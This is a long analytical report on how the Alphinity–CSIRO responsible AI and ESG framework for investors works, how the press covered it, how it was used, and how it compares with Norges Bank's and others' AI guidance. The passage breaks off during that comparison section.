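# Reception and uptake of the Alphinity–CSIRO responsible AI framework for investors

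## What the framework asks investors to do

Alphinity and CSIRO's *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024) is a free guide for people who invest in company shares. It sets out a three-step method, with spreadsheet templates, for judging how responsibly a company uses artificial intelligence. Responsible AI here means developing and using AI so that it benefits individuals and society while keeping the risk of harm low. Many investors weigh environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors, such as carbon emissions, working conditions or the competence of a board, alongside a company's financial results. The framework places a company's use of AI under those three headings.

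Alphinity is a Sydney asset manager founded in 2010. It invests in Australian and global shares and is mostly owned by its employees. Alphinity says it considers ESG factors because they can affect both the risk and the return of an investment. Its partner in the project was Data61, then the data and digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. CSIRO (2026) announced in May 2026 that it would combine its manufacturing unit and Data61 into a new unit called CSIRO Technology.

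### Origins and research

The two organisations began talking about sustainable technology early in 2022 and started the project in February 2023. They saw that ESG frameworks of the time covered some related issues, such as data privacy and cyber security, but had no measures of responsible AI. Australia also had eight AI Ethics Principles, which Data61 had helped to develop and the government had endorsed in 2019. Each principle is only a sentence or two long (AI systems "should be inclusive and accessible", for instance), so an investor would need to do a good deal of further work to score a company against it.

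The partners wanted somewhat different things from the work. In the partnership announcement published by CSIRO (2023) in June of that year, Jessica Cairns, Alphinity's head of ESG and sustainability, said investors would need to spot risks to companies' governance, operations and public standing. Liming Zhu, the CSIRO research director who led its responsible AI work, hoped the project would help Australian businesses attract global investment. By the release in April 2024, the ambition had grown. According to CSIRO's release statement, Alphinity hoped the framework and toolkit would become "an industry-wide standard", and Cairns wanted all investors, from pension funds to small fund managers, to include responsible AI in their ESG work.

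The framework is based mostly on interviews with 28 listed companies. The project team also reviewed the public documents of 25 more. Of the companies it invited, 34% declined (about 14 of 42, if all the others took part), citing reasons such as immature AI work or concern about market sensitivity.

Of the 28 companies interviewed, 40% (about eleven) had an internal policy on responsible AI and 10% (about three) had a public one, while 62% had an AI strategy or were starting one. In the desk reviews, all 25 companies had recently announced an AI initiative, but only 52% presented AI as a key opportunity in recent annual reports.

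These figures come from companies that were already interested in AI. In June 2023 Cairns had invited companies that were "more advanced in their adoption of AI" or actively exploring it, and some of those with the least progress to report declined. About 60% of the companies interviewed were Australian, and Alphinity and CSIRO classed 13 of the 28 as financial or information technology companies. The share of all listed companies with an internal AI policy was probably well below 40%.

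The figure for public policies also changed during the project. An interim brochure, CSIRO's *Introducing an ESG-AI investor framework* (2023), listed 30 interviews and put the share of companies with a *public* policy at 39%, about four times the final figure. Most likely, the team first counted internal policies as public ones. Eleven out of 28 companies is 39%, and the brochure's sector percentages only work out on a base of 28. The final figures are better to use because they separate internal policies from public ones.

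The framework asks investors to check whether a company has regular board reporting on AI, extra approval for sensitive uses and clear targets. All three came up in the interviews. Companies reported to their boards on AI irregularly, whereas climate change or workplace safety could be a standing agenda item. Microsoft required a central office to review every use of AI that it classed as sensitive. Accenture was among the few companies with public AI targets.

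The team's conclusion that a strong ESG record is a fair proxy for careful management of AI deserves more suspicion. The team reasoned that a company that thinks about its effects on people will do the same with a new technology. That may be true, but the team offered examples and did not test the claim. The full report says such companies "are likely to" take the same care with AI, while Alphinity's *A Responsible AI Framework for Investors*, a short summary for its own readers, drops the qualification and says they "will".

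### Step 1: rating the uses of AI

An investor begins with how a company uses AI. The template lists 27 uses across nine sectors, and the project team has already rated each one, so an investor can screen many companies without speaking to them. The aim is to find the uses with high materiality. Materiality is how much an issue could matter to a company's value or to its effects on people and the environment.

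Three factors determine the rating:

- Regulatory risk follows the categories of the European Union's AI Act. A use can carry unacceptable risk (a public authority's social scoring, which the Act bans), high risk (credit scoring, CV screening), medium risk (systems that interact with people and must tell them so) or low risk (spam filters). The team added a category for uses whose risk nobody has settled.
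- Environmental and social impacts, good and bad, cover nine topics, among them greenhouse gas emissions, human rights, labour management and data privacy.
- Impact scope records whether the effects stay within an industry or could spread through the wider economy.

Put as arithmetic, materiality is a weighted sum:

F = w₁R + w₂I + w₃S

Here R is regulatory risk, I is environmental and social impact, S is impact scope, and each w is the weight of its factor. The published report does not give the weights, the cut-offs between low, medium and high, or a rule for converting words such as "medium" or "industry" into numbers. Investors can use the ratings in the template, but they cannot reproduce them from the report or be sure that they are rating a new use the same way.

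In the report's worked example, an investor assesses an unnamed Australian consumer company that already uses AI for supply chain management, floor design, stock management and an internal chatbot, and is exploring it for marketing and customer service. The investor finds two material uses. Tracing goods through the supply chain has medium regulatory risk, high environmental and social impact and industry-wide scope. The customer service and marketing use has medium risk, medium impact and the same scope. The overall rating for both is medium.

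Suppose, for illustration, that low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, that industry scope counts as 2, and that a use is high if it scores at least 2.5. With equal weights, supply chain tracing scores (2 + 3 + 2) / 3, or about 2.3, and is medium. If an investor cares most about effects on people and the environment and gives that factor half the total weight, the score rises to 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5, which is high. The customer use scores 2 under any weights that sum to one. A reasonable change of weights can therefore move a use into another band. Many formulas fit the example, so it is unclear which one the team intended.

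The example also has gaps and inconsistencies. The investor supposedly identified four uses, but the text lists five. A row for "future uptake" appears beside the three factors with no explanation of its role. Supply chain tracing gets a medium regulatory rating because it "interacts with humans", which is an odd description of software that tracks goods. These problems don't invalidate the method, but they will confuse readers trying to learn it from its only full demonstration.

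### Step 2: ten tests of governance

Next the investor looks at how the company oversees its AI, using ten yes-or-no indicators. The investor can answer some of them from public documents. For the rest, Alphinity and CSIRO recommend a brief conversation with the company's investor relations staff. A company with 0 to 3 points is rated weak, one with 4 to 7 moderate and one with 8 to 10 strong. The last column below gives the results for the consumer company.

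| Indicator | What earns a point | Consumer company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Board accountability | The board or a committee has explicit responsibility for responsible AI and receives a structured report at least once a year | Yes |
| 2. Board capability | At least one director has strong technology-related experience | Yes |
| 3. Public policy | The company publishes a responsible AI policy in line with recognised standards | No |
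| 4. Sensitive uses | The policy covers high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, and requires extra approval for them | Yes |
| 5. Target | Clear targets support the policy, such as a share of the workforce trained | No |
| 6. Dedicated responsibility | A person or team oversees responsible AI, possibly alongside other duties | Yes |
| 7. Employee awareness | A specific program teaches employees about AI and its ethical side | No |
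| 8. System integration | The policy runs through risk management, product development and purchasing | Yes |
| 9. AI incidents | The company tracks incidents and reports them internally | No |
| 10. Metrics | The company reports measures linked to the policy to outsiders | No |

The company scores 5 out of 10, which is moderate. Its internal policy bans high-risk uses such as facial recognition for in-store surveillance, which earns the point for sensitive uses even though the company has never published the policy.

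### Step 3: the detailed questions

The deep dive is for companies that invest heavily in AI and have material uses of it. It has eight leading questions, one for each of the ethics principles, as well as 42 more specific questions and 43 suggested metrics. Under fairness, for example, an investor asks whether the company guards against racial or gender bias in the data behind an AI system. Under contestability, which is people's ability to challenge what an AI system decides about them, the investor asks about complaints procedures. The metrics there include the number of complaints and the time taken to resolve them. Some of these metrics need careful interpretation, because a low number of complaints could mean either that the system is fair or that people can't find the complaints form.

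Investors score each specific question from 0 to 5 and rate each principle as unacceptable, weak, acceptable or strong. The report has no rule for converting the scores into a rating. Investors can ask only the eight leading questions, or filter the list by principle or ESG topic, and keep the full assessment for companies that combine high-risk uses with poor governance scores.

Answering the questions requires engagement, the investment industry's term for talks in which an investor questions a company and asks it to change or disclose something. In the example, the investor decides to engage because of the two medium-rated uses, the moderate governance score and a worry about the reputational risk of the customer service tool. The investor chooses four of the eight principles and arranges a call with the company's responsible AI officer or a similar expert.

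The company is weak on human, social and environmental wellbeing because it has not assessed the environmental or social impact of its AI systems. It is rated "moderate" on human-centred values, although the four-point scale has no such rating. It keeps a human in the loop, but its modern slavery statement leaves out AI. Privacy and security are weak. Accountability is acceptable because the company has clear roles and a system for handling serious incidents, though it does not mention keeping records that would let someone trace what an AI system did.

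The investor comes away with four requests to make of the company:

- publish a responsible AI policy or framework
- carry out a social impact assessment of AI in its supply chain and in its customer and marketing work
- set up a program to improve employees' understanding of AI
- disclose more about privacy and security, in particular about audits and compliance with privacy law

This list is probably the most useful product of the exercise for an investor, because the requests are specific enough that the investor can check a year later whether the company has met them.

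### What the scores reward

The governance score is simple to use, but it weights every indicator equally. A company earns as much for having a director with a technology background, who may know little about AI, as it does for publishing a policy or having a working system for tracking incidents. There are 252 ways to score 5 out of 10, so companies with that score may have little in common.

The consumer company needs three more points to move from moderate to strong. It could reach 8 by publishing the policy it already has, attaching a target to it and reporting some metrics, but it would still have no awareness program for its employees and no internal tracking of AI incidents. An otherwise identical competitor that trained its staff and tracked every incident but published nothing would score 7 and remain moderate, even though most people would rather invest in it, or at least buy from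 it.

The deep dive also marks the consumer company down partly for what it has not shown. The company has "appropriate privacy and security policies and processes in place", but it rates weak on privacy because the investor found too little evidence of regular audits and reporting and too little information on compliance with privacy law. It also loses marks on human-centred values for not disclosing how diverse its AI team is. A company that documents its work well can therefore outscore one that behaves better but documents less.

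Marking this way has some merit, because an investor cannot give credit for an audit that may never have happened, and a company that cannot produce evidence of its safeguards may well not have them. The call with the company's expert also lets a firm that publishes little explain itself in private. But the firm has to agree to talk, and a third of the companies that the project team invited to an interview would not do so. The call also leaves the investor relying on the company's own account. The team knew of this danger. The interim brochure had told investors to examine "not just what is being said, but what is being done", and the final report describes repeated cases of companies that had responsible AI frameworks but showed little sign of having put them into practice. None of the three steps includes an independent check, such as testing an AI system or speaking to the people it affects.

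Alphinity and CSIRO built the framework to be flexible. Investors can use the steps singly or together, and because the templates are spreadsheets under a Creative Commons licence, they can double the weight of incident tracking, for example, or change the threshold between moderate and strong. Investors still have to make the final decision themselves, using the scores as an input.

Alphinity and CSIRO also regard better disclosure as a goal in its own right. They expected few companies to meet every requirement at first, and hoped that repeated questions from investors would push more of them to publish. Zhu argued at the release that until companies routinely share their policies and actual numbers, investors need to know where to look for signs of responsible use. On that view, the framework deliberately rewards companies for publishing, since outsiders can only check what they can see.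 This is a good reason to want disclosure but a weaker reason to combine disclosure and conduct in a single score, because an investor who sees only the total cannot tell which of them earned the points.

The flexibility also makes scores harder to compare between asset managers. If one manager doubles the weight on incidents and another drops the test for directors, a 7 from the first no longer means the same as a 7 from the second. This hardly matters to a firm comparing the companies in its own portfolio, but it matters a good deal for a framework that its makers hoped would become the industry standard.

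## Press coverage, downloads and professional attention

According to the team's own figures, published in the academic paper *Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024), 23 media outlets covered the framework's release within 24 hours. Within a week, people had downloaded the report more than 1,000 times and the templates about 100 times. The team also had a booth at a large investor conference and held follow-up meetings with investment firms.

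That paper's eight authors all worked for CSIRO or Alphinity, and no outsider seems to have published comparable figures. The paper's numbers are plausible, and CSIRO was well placed to count downloads because it hosts the files. The numbers are evidence that people saw the framework, but they don't show whether anyone used it to judge a company.

A meeting with an investment firm is slightly better evidence of investor interest than a booth, which mostly shows that the team wanted to reach investors. The firm has to set aside time for a meeting, though many firms take meetings about tools they never use. Lee and colleagues also quoted two social media comments without saying who wrote them. The comments are almost no evidence of interest, because they chose which ones to quote and the writers could have been pension fund executives or friends of the project.

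### What the downloads can show

Alphinity and CSIRO let anyone download the report, but people who wanted the templates first had to fill in a form with their contact details. The ten-to-one ratio of report downloads to template downloads may give some indication of how many readers were seriously interested, because someone who provides contact details to get blank spreadsheets is probably more interested than someone who clicks on a free report.

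The ratio could still understate or overstate investors' use of the framework. Forms put people off, including some who would have used the templates. An analyst who did fill in the form could share the files with a whole team without adding to the count, and an investor can do part of the work without the templates because the ten governance tests are in the report. But a consultant, a student or a company expecting difficult questions from shareholders might want the templates for purposes other than investing.

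The published figures fit two very different hypothetical cases equally well. If the form turned away half of those who wanted the templates, about 200 people wanted them in the first week. If only 30 of the 100 downloads went to people at investment firms, and half of those people never opened the files, 15 might have tried the method.

The figures also cover only the first week, when interest in a new report is usually highest. Some readers may have gone back for the templates months later. CSIRO does not appear to have published a later count.

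### What the press added

Alphinity published its media release on its website, so readers can easily check what each outlet added. Five stories from the launch show how these additions varied.

The most substantial story, *Investor framework bridges AI ethics and ESG* (Brookes, 2024), appeared on 29 April 2024 on InnovationAus, a technology and policy news site. Brookes had evidently consulted the report, because the story quotes a line from it about how rarely companies share their responsible AI metrics. The story also gives some background on Australia's AI ethics principles and on how little guidance investors had. Its quotations from Jessica Cairns of Alphinity and Liming Zhu of CSIRO, however, come directly from the release.

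*Alphinity and CSIRO launch responsible AI toolkit* (Siljic, 2024) covered the launch a week later in Money Management, a trade publication for the wealth management industry. It includes the report's length (32 pages) and the three factors behind a materiality rating, which are not in the release. Of the five outlets, only Money Management mentioned that the Responsible Investment Association Australasia, an industry body, had just launched its own AI toolkit. All the story's quotations from Cairns and Zhu are also in the release, although its wording, with Cairns explaining and Zhu elaborating, suggests an interview.

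ChannelLife, a news site for technology resellers, paraphrased the release and garbled parts of it. Williams (2024), in *Alphinity & CSIRO launch Responsible AI framework for investing*, wrote that both partners "expect" the toolkit to become an industry standard. Alphinity had said only that it hoped so, and CSIRO writes on its download page that it hopes investors will adopt the tools as standard practice. Williams also reversed Zhu's point about disclosure. Zhu wanted investors to know where to look while companies still publish little, but Williams wrote that they will not know where to look until companies publish more, which would leave the framework with no purpose. One of the story's quotations from Zhu joins the start of one sentence in the release to the end of another.

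The other two outlets added nothing substantial. Professional Planner, which serves financial planners, cut the release to a few short paragraphs without quotations. Dynamic Business' *Alphinity and CSIRO partner on open-source toolkit for responsible AI investing* has a reworded opening and then follows the release almost word for word. Both, like Money Management, repeated Alphinity's statement that the research had involved "more than 28" companies, although the report gives the number of interviews as 28. The slip is trivial, but it shows how closely the outlets copied the release.

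None of the five outlets criticised the framework or quoted anyone from outside Alphinity and CSIRO. Reporters could have sought comment from Accenture, Commonwealth Bank, Shell or Mirvac, which the release named as participants in the research.

The count of 23 outlets ended a day after the launch, so it missed the ChannelLife story of 1 May and the Money Management story of 6 May. The total was probably at least 25. But counting outlets doesn't separate reporters who read the report from editors who pasted in the release. These five stories are not a random sample of the coverage, and there may be a better article among the rest. They are good evidence that the release circulated widely, but very little evidence of what anyone thought of the framework.

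Money Management had been following the project for a year by then, and its first story drew the only open scepticism in this coverage. Dew (2023), in *AI presents greater threat than climate change*, reported on a podcast in which the Alphinity portfolio manager Mary Manning worried about sentient machines taking over. Cairns named more practical risks, including bad data, gender bias and unsafe products, and called AI "a great opportunity for businesses". Two readers commented on the story. One recalled that AI had also been fashionable in the early 1990s, and the other thought climate change was the more urgent threat. Both were responding to Manning's warning, a year before the framework existed.

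Dew also reported that Alphinity hoped to publish the joint report around September or October 2023, but it came out about half a year late. In June 2023 Money Management ran a second story, *Alphinity teams up with CSIRO on responsible AI framework* (Nath, 2023), about the formal announcement of the research.

### Podcasts, a library and a government guide

Two podcasts for responsible investment professionals gave Alphinity more room to explain its work. FS Sustainability's *Responsible AI use in corporates with Jessica Cairns* is a ten-minute episode of *The Greener Way*, released on 24 December 2024. Its advertised topics were what responsible AI looks like in practice and how investors should approach the risks and opportunities. ESG in 10's *Navigating Responsible AI* covered the research findings, Alphinity's engagement with companies and the framework itself, which the producers called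 "groundbreaking" in their notes. The *Greener Way* episode is the more useful evidence of the two because it shows that a trade journalist still thought the subject worth covering eight months after the launch, when the release was no longer news. But the guests on both shows came from Alphinity, so the interviews are weak evidence of whether the framework works for other investors.

Altiorem, an online sustainable finance library with free membership, lists the report by Alphinity and CSIRO and has a separate page, *Integrating ESG and AI*, for the academic paper. That page has a much fuller summary than any of the news stories. It reports that most of the 27 uses of AI were rated medium risk, that 53% of the assessment questions derive from the EU's AI Act, and that the 28 companies may not be representative. It also recommends broader testing. The last two points are the closest thing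 to criticism in the trade material, but they appear to repeat limitations acknowledged in the paper. Altiorem does not show how many members opened either page. A listing makes the framework easier to find but does not necessarily mean that Altiorem endorses the method.

The Australian government gave the framework its most substantial outside attention. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *AI and ESG*, published in October 2024, is an introductory guide for people who handle ESG matters inside companies. It describes the framework, reprints the chart that maps 12 ESG topics against the eight ethics principles, and includes an appendix of questions and metrics from the deep dive. It also links to the download page. The Centre acknowledged that the framework takes an investor's point of view but recommended it to company staff as "a good resource". The guide brought the framework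 to a new audience and let anyone read many of the deep-dive questions without filling in CSIRO's form. Altiorem's *AI and ESG*, the library's summary of the guide, repeats the description of the framework.

There are two reasons not to give this too much weight. First, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre had ties to the project and to CSIRO. Alphinity and CSIRO listed one of its members in the project team, and the guide cites an earlier publication of the Centre under CSIRO's name. Second, the guide describes the framework without assessing it. For example, it quotes at length the team's untested claim about strong ESG records without questioning it. Its list of first steps for readers includes a free course, the government's Voluntary AI Safety Standard and the Centre's own AI Impact Navigator, but does not name the framework.

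### Academic citations

The team's second paper from the same interviews, *Achieving Responsible AI through ESG* (Perera, Lee and colleagues, 2024), focuses on what the companies said and on the gap between their internal policies and what they disclosed. It cites the framework, but the same eight people wrote both papers, so the citation does not show that the work had reached anyone new. It is unclear whether either paper has since passed peer review, which would in any case assess the research and not whether investors had adopted the framework.

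One citation by other academics has been found, though there may be more. It is in *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), a broad survey of the field with a short section on ESG. The survey appears to reword the abstracts of the two papers without assessing them, and it keeps the first person, so the CSIRO team's recommendations appear as "our main suggestions". It also uses the same reference number for the interview study and a "statistically valid" tool for measuring how mature a company's responsible AI is. The framework is not a tool of that kind, but a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that it had been statistically validated.

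No published critique of the framework has been found. This more likely means that few people have examined the method closely in print than that experts are content with it. The missing weights and the muddled worked example are easy to spot, and a reviewer who had tried to reproduce a rating would probably have criticised them. Investors who ran into the same problems may have set their own weights without publishing a complaint.

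### The years since, and the missing survey

No news story from 2025 or 2026 has turned up that names the framework, though there may well be some. The follow-up that is easy to find is Alphinity's own *One Year On*, which looks back on a year of applying the framework to the firm's investments.

The lack of follow-up news coverage is weak evidence about whether investors use the framework, since coverage would probably be about as sparse if dozens of firms did. Reporters seldom return to a free set of spreadsheets without a specific reason, and an asset manager that has added ten questions to its company research has no reason to announce it.

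A survey could tell these apart. At the end of their 2024 paper, Lee and colleagues said they planned to survey people who had downloaded the framework. More than two years later, there is no sign of any results. The team may have dropped the idea, received too few replies to publish, or kept the results private. It had contact details for everyone who filled in the form for the templates. Even a few replies would have been useful. If 20 people had replied and five of them had used the templates to score a company, the survey would have confirmed five users, whereas download counts cannot confirm any.

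## Use by Alphinity, by companies and by other investors

Alphinity is the only investor known to have used the framework. In *One Year On*, its review of May 2025, Alphinity reported "40+ company meetings" on responsible AI. That total includes the 28 research interviews of 2023, which took place before the framework was released. The other 15 meetings came after the release, and Alphinity said that insights from the framework guided them. Those 15 equal roughly 7% of the about 200 meetings Alphinity has with companies on ESG topics each year.

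Alphinity also shared the framework with at least 12 companies, including Netflix, the retail group Wesfarmers and the energy supplier Origin. Sharing the framework takes much less work than using it to score a company on ten governance indicators. The review contains no scores, so it is unclear how often Alphinity completed all of the framework's steps.

### What Alphinity learned and asked for

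The review covers nine companies in some detail. Aristocrat Leisure, an Australian maker of gambling machines and mobile games, is the only one that Alphinity explicitly said it had assessed with the framework. Aristocrat was using generative AI for coding, creative work and marketing. A central working group regularly reviewed its uses of AI, the board received updates at least twice a year, and the company surveyed employees about the effects of AI tools. Alphinity considered this a good foundation and suggested a responsible AI policy as the next step. On these facts, Aristocrat would probably earn the framework's points for board accountability and dedicated responsibility, but miss the one for a public policy. Alphinity did not say how Aristocrat did on the other seven points.

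CaixaBank, a Spanish bank, is investing €5 billion in AI and has had early success with it in customer service, call centres and coding. Alphinity spoke to the bank's head of data governance and was satisfied that the bank was ready for European AI regulation. It recommended that the bank publish a responsible AI policy and say more about how it puts the policy into practice. Alphinity's *2025 Responsible Investment Report* (2026) adds that the bank already had an internal policy. Alphinity repeated the recommendation at a later meeting.

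The French electrical equipment company Schneider Electric met Alphinity in December 2024, while it was preparing an AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. The company already had a program for managing bias and discrimination. Alphinity gave Schneider the framework report as feedback and recommended that it publish a policy, but did not say whether Schneider used any of the material.

Thermo Fisher Scientific, a US healthcare company, uses AI in clinical trials, where it can help detect disease and discover drugs. A bioethics committee set up in 2019 guides the company's work on responsible AI. The committee's experts were drafting a policy commitment, which Alphinity encouraged the company to publish.

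Nvidia, the chip designer, gave the most informative answer. The AI ethics committee it set up in 2024 recommended extra testing and guardrails for one product, which led to stricter checks on certain customers before a sale. The development and sales teams adopted the changes. This is Nvidia's own account, passed on by Alphinity. The governance indicators would barely reflect the committee's effect on the product and its sale, because a company earns the same point for having a committee whether or not it has changed anything.

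Alphinity asked seven of the nine companies to publish a responsible AI policy. The exceptions were Nvidia and the energy company AGL, which was still choosing its governance structure. Commonwealth Bank was the only one of the seven that Alphinity reported as having published a policy. The request is easy to meet and to check, so it is a sensible place to start.

At the end of the review Alphinity listed three priorities for its talks with companies:

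- a published responsible AI policy
- controls suited to each use of AI, ideally with a stated position on high-risk or sensitive uses
- awareness of outside standards for responsible AI, and practices in line with them

Alphinity welcomed ISO 27001 as a new AI safety standard, but ISO 27001 is an older standard for information security. Alphinity probably meant ISO 42001, which covers the management of AI systems.

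It also named the figures it still wanted companies to disclose: AI incidents, AI's energy use, savings from AI, the number and results of AI audits, and the number and types of complaints. An investor would learn far more about a company's conduct from the figures on incidents, audits and complaints than from a policy. Two years after the project team interviewed its 28 companies, Alphinity still described this kind of disclosure as in its early stages.

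### Scores, votes and trades

Alphinity has built the framework into a larger system for rating companies. Its analysts score more than 40 ESG topics, including responsible AI, from 1 (high opportunity) to 5 (high threat). For each topic that matters to a company, they also score its management from 1 (lagging) to 3 (leading). The worst combinations go into a risk register, and the company receives an overall risk level from 1 (low) to 4 (avoid). Alphinity will not hold a company at level 4. The responsible AI framework supplies a score to this process, so Alphinity presumably has results for many of its holdings. Alphinity's annual reports do not appear to give a framework score for any named company.

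In 2024, shareholders of Alphabet and Microsoft voted on whether each company should report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. According to Alphinity's *2024 ESG and Sustainability Report*, the firm voted for the proposal at Alphabet, because Alphabet disclosed nothing on the subject, and against it at Microsoft. It justified the Microsoft vote partly by the 2023 research interview, which had left it comfortable with the company's governance, and partly by a transparency report on responsible AI that Microsoft had since published. This is the clearest case of the project affecting how Alphinity acted as a shareholder. However, the influence came from the interview, which an investor who only downloaded the templates would not have had.

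In 2025 Alphinity supported a proposal for stronger board oversight of the human rights risks of AI at Amazon, and cited the vote as an example of the framework in use. It opposed another proposal at Amazon, for a report on how data centres affected the company's climate commitments, because it thought Amazon's disclosure was already excellent. Alphinity backed only 19% of shareholder proposals in 2024 and 14% in 2025, so its support at Alphabet and Amazon was not routine. Still, it might have voted the same way without the framework, since many investors who have never seen the templates also want boards to oversee AI.

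There is much less evidence that the framework affected buying and selling. Before investing in Netflix, Alphinity identified the misuse of generative AI in making films and series as a possible risk, partly because worries about AI had contributed to the Hollywood strikes of 2023. It met Netflix twice, learned that the company had internal guidelines on generative AI, and suggested publishing them. But Alphinity said it had found the risk through its general ESG review, and it did not say that Netflix's answers changed its decision.

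Meta comes closest to being a case where Alphinity resized a holding because of its AI assessment. Alphinity put Meta at risk level 3 (high) and listed position sizing (deliberately choosing how much to hold) among its responses. But responsible AI was one of seven issues behind that treatment, alongside data privacy, cyber crime and corporate governance, so nobody outside Alphinity can tell whether the AI assessment affected the size of the holding.

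Alphinity has said more about decisions that involved its other frameworks. It reported that CaixaBank, DBS and NatWest passed its assessment for financial companies and that it then bought shares in all three. It also named Howmet and Codan as companies it had approved after a new review process for defence stocks. A company that fails Alphinity's governance assessment goes straight to level 4. If the responsible AI framework had determined a purchase or a sale, Alphinity would probably have mentioned it. The framework seems to shape Alphinity's questions and some of its votes, but to have little direct effect on what it owns.

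Alphinity has kept using and developing the framework, which suggests that it did not write it only for publicity. During 2025 it extended the framework to the supply chain behind AI, including chip factories, data centres and cloud services. It held 23 more engagements for this purpose and sent its head of responsible investment to meet companies in Korea, Taiwan and China. For example, it discussed the effects of chip production on local water supplies with the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Alphinity also added a governance indicator on whether a company applies its AI commitments to its purchasing and suppliers, and a deep-dive indicator on the environmental impact of AI.

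Adding the 23 engagements to the earlier 15 could count some meetings twice, such as the one with Nvidia in January 2025, because both counts cover the first months of that year. Because of the new indicator, Alphinity's governance scores may no longer be comparable with those of an investor who uses the 2024 templates.

### Medibank and MercadoLibre

The framework is also meant to guide companies, and the best example of one using it is Medibank, an Australian health insurer. Medibank uses AI to support customer calls and analyse healthcare data, and it suffered a major data breach in 2022. In the 2025 review, Alphinity said that Medibank had adopted the framework to benchmark its practices. A year later, Alphinity added that Medibank had since set up a working group that checks each use of AI for risks to customers, data and the company's reputation before it goes ahead.

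If that order is right, the framework may have helped change how Medibank runs its AI. Alphinity counted the working group as a milestone that met its main request. But an insurer with Medibank's history had strong reasons to set up such a group anyway, and its talks with Alphinity began in early 2024, before the framework's release. Medibank has been slower to act on the request for a public policy. Alphinity wrote in May 2025 that Medibank was considering it, and wrote in a report published a year later that it still was.

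Alphinity said much less about MercadoLibre, the Latin American online marketplace and payments company. In the 2025 review, it wrote that the company had found the framework helpful in guiding its internal practices. Such guidance is clearly relevant to MercadoLibre, which uses data from its marketplace to offer loans to people whom banks serve poorly. Alphinity flagged this kind of lending for bias and regulatory risk. "Helpful" could mean anything from the company rewriting its lending process to it simply being polite.

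Both accounts come from Alphinity, which has an interest in the framework's success. Companies also have some reason to speak well of a document written by a current or potential shareholder. The claim about Medibank is the more credible of the two because it is specific and Medibank could easily contradict it. A statement from Medibank about what it compared and what it changed as a result would be much better evidence.

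### Commonwealth Bank

Alphinity wrote in the 2025 review that in 2023 it had suggested that Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, publish its responsible AI policy, and that the bank did so later that year. The framework did not come out until 2024, so on these dates it cannot have caused the publication.

It is uncertain when Commonwealth Bank published its AI policy. Alphinity wrote in its report on 2024 that the bank had published it that year. The timeline in the bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) shows that it started to implement the policy and a set of principles in 2023, but not when it made them public. The bank's web page *Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out six principles, is undated. In October 2024 the bank's chair, Paul O'Malley, told shareholders at the annual meeting that it had already developed six principles, AAP reported in *CBA chair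 says ethical principles will govern AI use*. Even if the bank published the policy in 2024, it already had one before the framework existed.

Alphinity's conversation could still have encouraged the bank to publish, but the bank had other advice too. In 2023 it began working with Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation that specialises in responsible AI, and it had earlier joined the government's pilot of the AI Ethics Principles. Alphinity cautioned that it is one of many stakeholders asking for changes and sometimes cannot know whether its engagement produced a result.

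Commonwealth Bank probably influenced the framework too. CSIRO named it as a participant in the research, so the bank's practices were part of the evidence behind the framework. A company that helped shape the framework's standard of good practice will tend to do well by that standard, even if it never reads the framework.

### Other asset managers and pension funds

A web search found no public statement by another asset manager or a pension fund that it uses the framework. The results were mostly Alphinity's and CSIRO's own pages, launch coverage and podcasts. Other investors may still use it, since large investors describe their talks with companies in long annual stewardship reports, where a single line about a set of AI questions is easy to miss. A firmer answer would require reading those reports one by one.

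Alphinity said that it took part in more than 30 meetings and presentations about the project in 2024, and that asset owners and other managers had shown "significant interest". It also presented in Toronto at the global conference of the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed network of investors. But it named no investor that went on to use the framework. Alphinity wanted the framework to become an industry standard and was willing to name Medibank, so it had good reason to name an investor too. The fact that it didn't is modest evidence that it knew of few or none, although some investors may have asked for confidentiality.

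Some large managers have written their own questions. *AI Ethics and Regulation* (Low and Berkow, 2026) sets out what AllianceBernstein, a US asset manager, thinks investors should ask boards and executives about AI. At least four of its questions closely match the framework's governance indicators: whether the board has enough expertise, whether the company has published a responsible AI policy, whether someone is responsible for AI risks, and how the company tracks incidents. The paper does not mention Alphinity or CSIRO in its analysis or alongside these questions.

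The overlap is poor evidence of borrowing, because almost anyone writing questions about AI oversight would include these four. Low and Berkow also ask about copyright in training data, and whether a company meets the strictest rules everywhere or follows each country's rules separately. None of the ten indicators covers either subject. AllianceBernstein most likely wrote its list independently. Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, also uses its own guidance when it raises AI with company boards. An investor with a research staff can write a list of questions in a few days, so it has little need to adopt a competitor's.

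Smaller firms have more to gain from free templates, but they could easily use them without outsiders knowing. The licence named on CSIRO's *RAI ESG Report* page requires credit only from people who share the templates or an adapted version of them. An analyst can fill in the spreadsheet, question a company on a private call and file the result without telling anyone. Firms also tend to add the parts they like to their own systems, as Alphinity did, and after a year or two a question copied from the framework looks like any of the firm's other questions.

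Even a few dozen investors could use the framework privately in this way without outsiders noticing, but an industry-wide standard would be hard to miss. If most investors were using the framework, companies would keep receiving the same questions and would start to publish answers, and consultants would advertise help with the scores.

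## Comparison with Norges Bank, World Benchmarking Alliance and RIAA guidance

Norges Bank Investment Management, the World Benchmarking Alliance and the Responsible Investment Association Australasia (RIAA) also published their own AI guidance or demands between 2022 and 2024. These publications address many of the same topics as the Alphinity–CSIRO framework, but an investor who followed them could reach quite different conclusions about the same company.

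### Three other approaches

Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the largest shareholders in the world. In August 2023 its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, and its chief governance and compliance officer, Carine Smith Ihenacho, set out what the fund expects of companies that develop or use AI. The fund holds boards accountable and expects them to oversee the company's AI policy and have enough expertise for the risks the company runs. It expects companies to be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their AI systems, and to tell people when they are dealing with one. Companies should also manage risks to people and society as well as to the business, and let independent parties verify and regularly audit their systems. The Alphinity–CSIRO framework's ten governance indicators do not include an outside audit.

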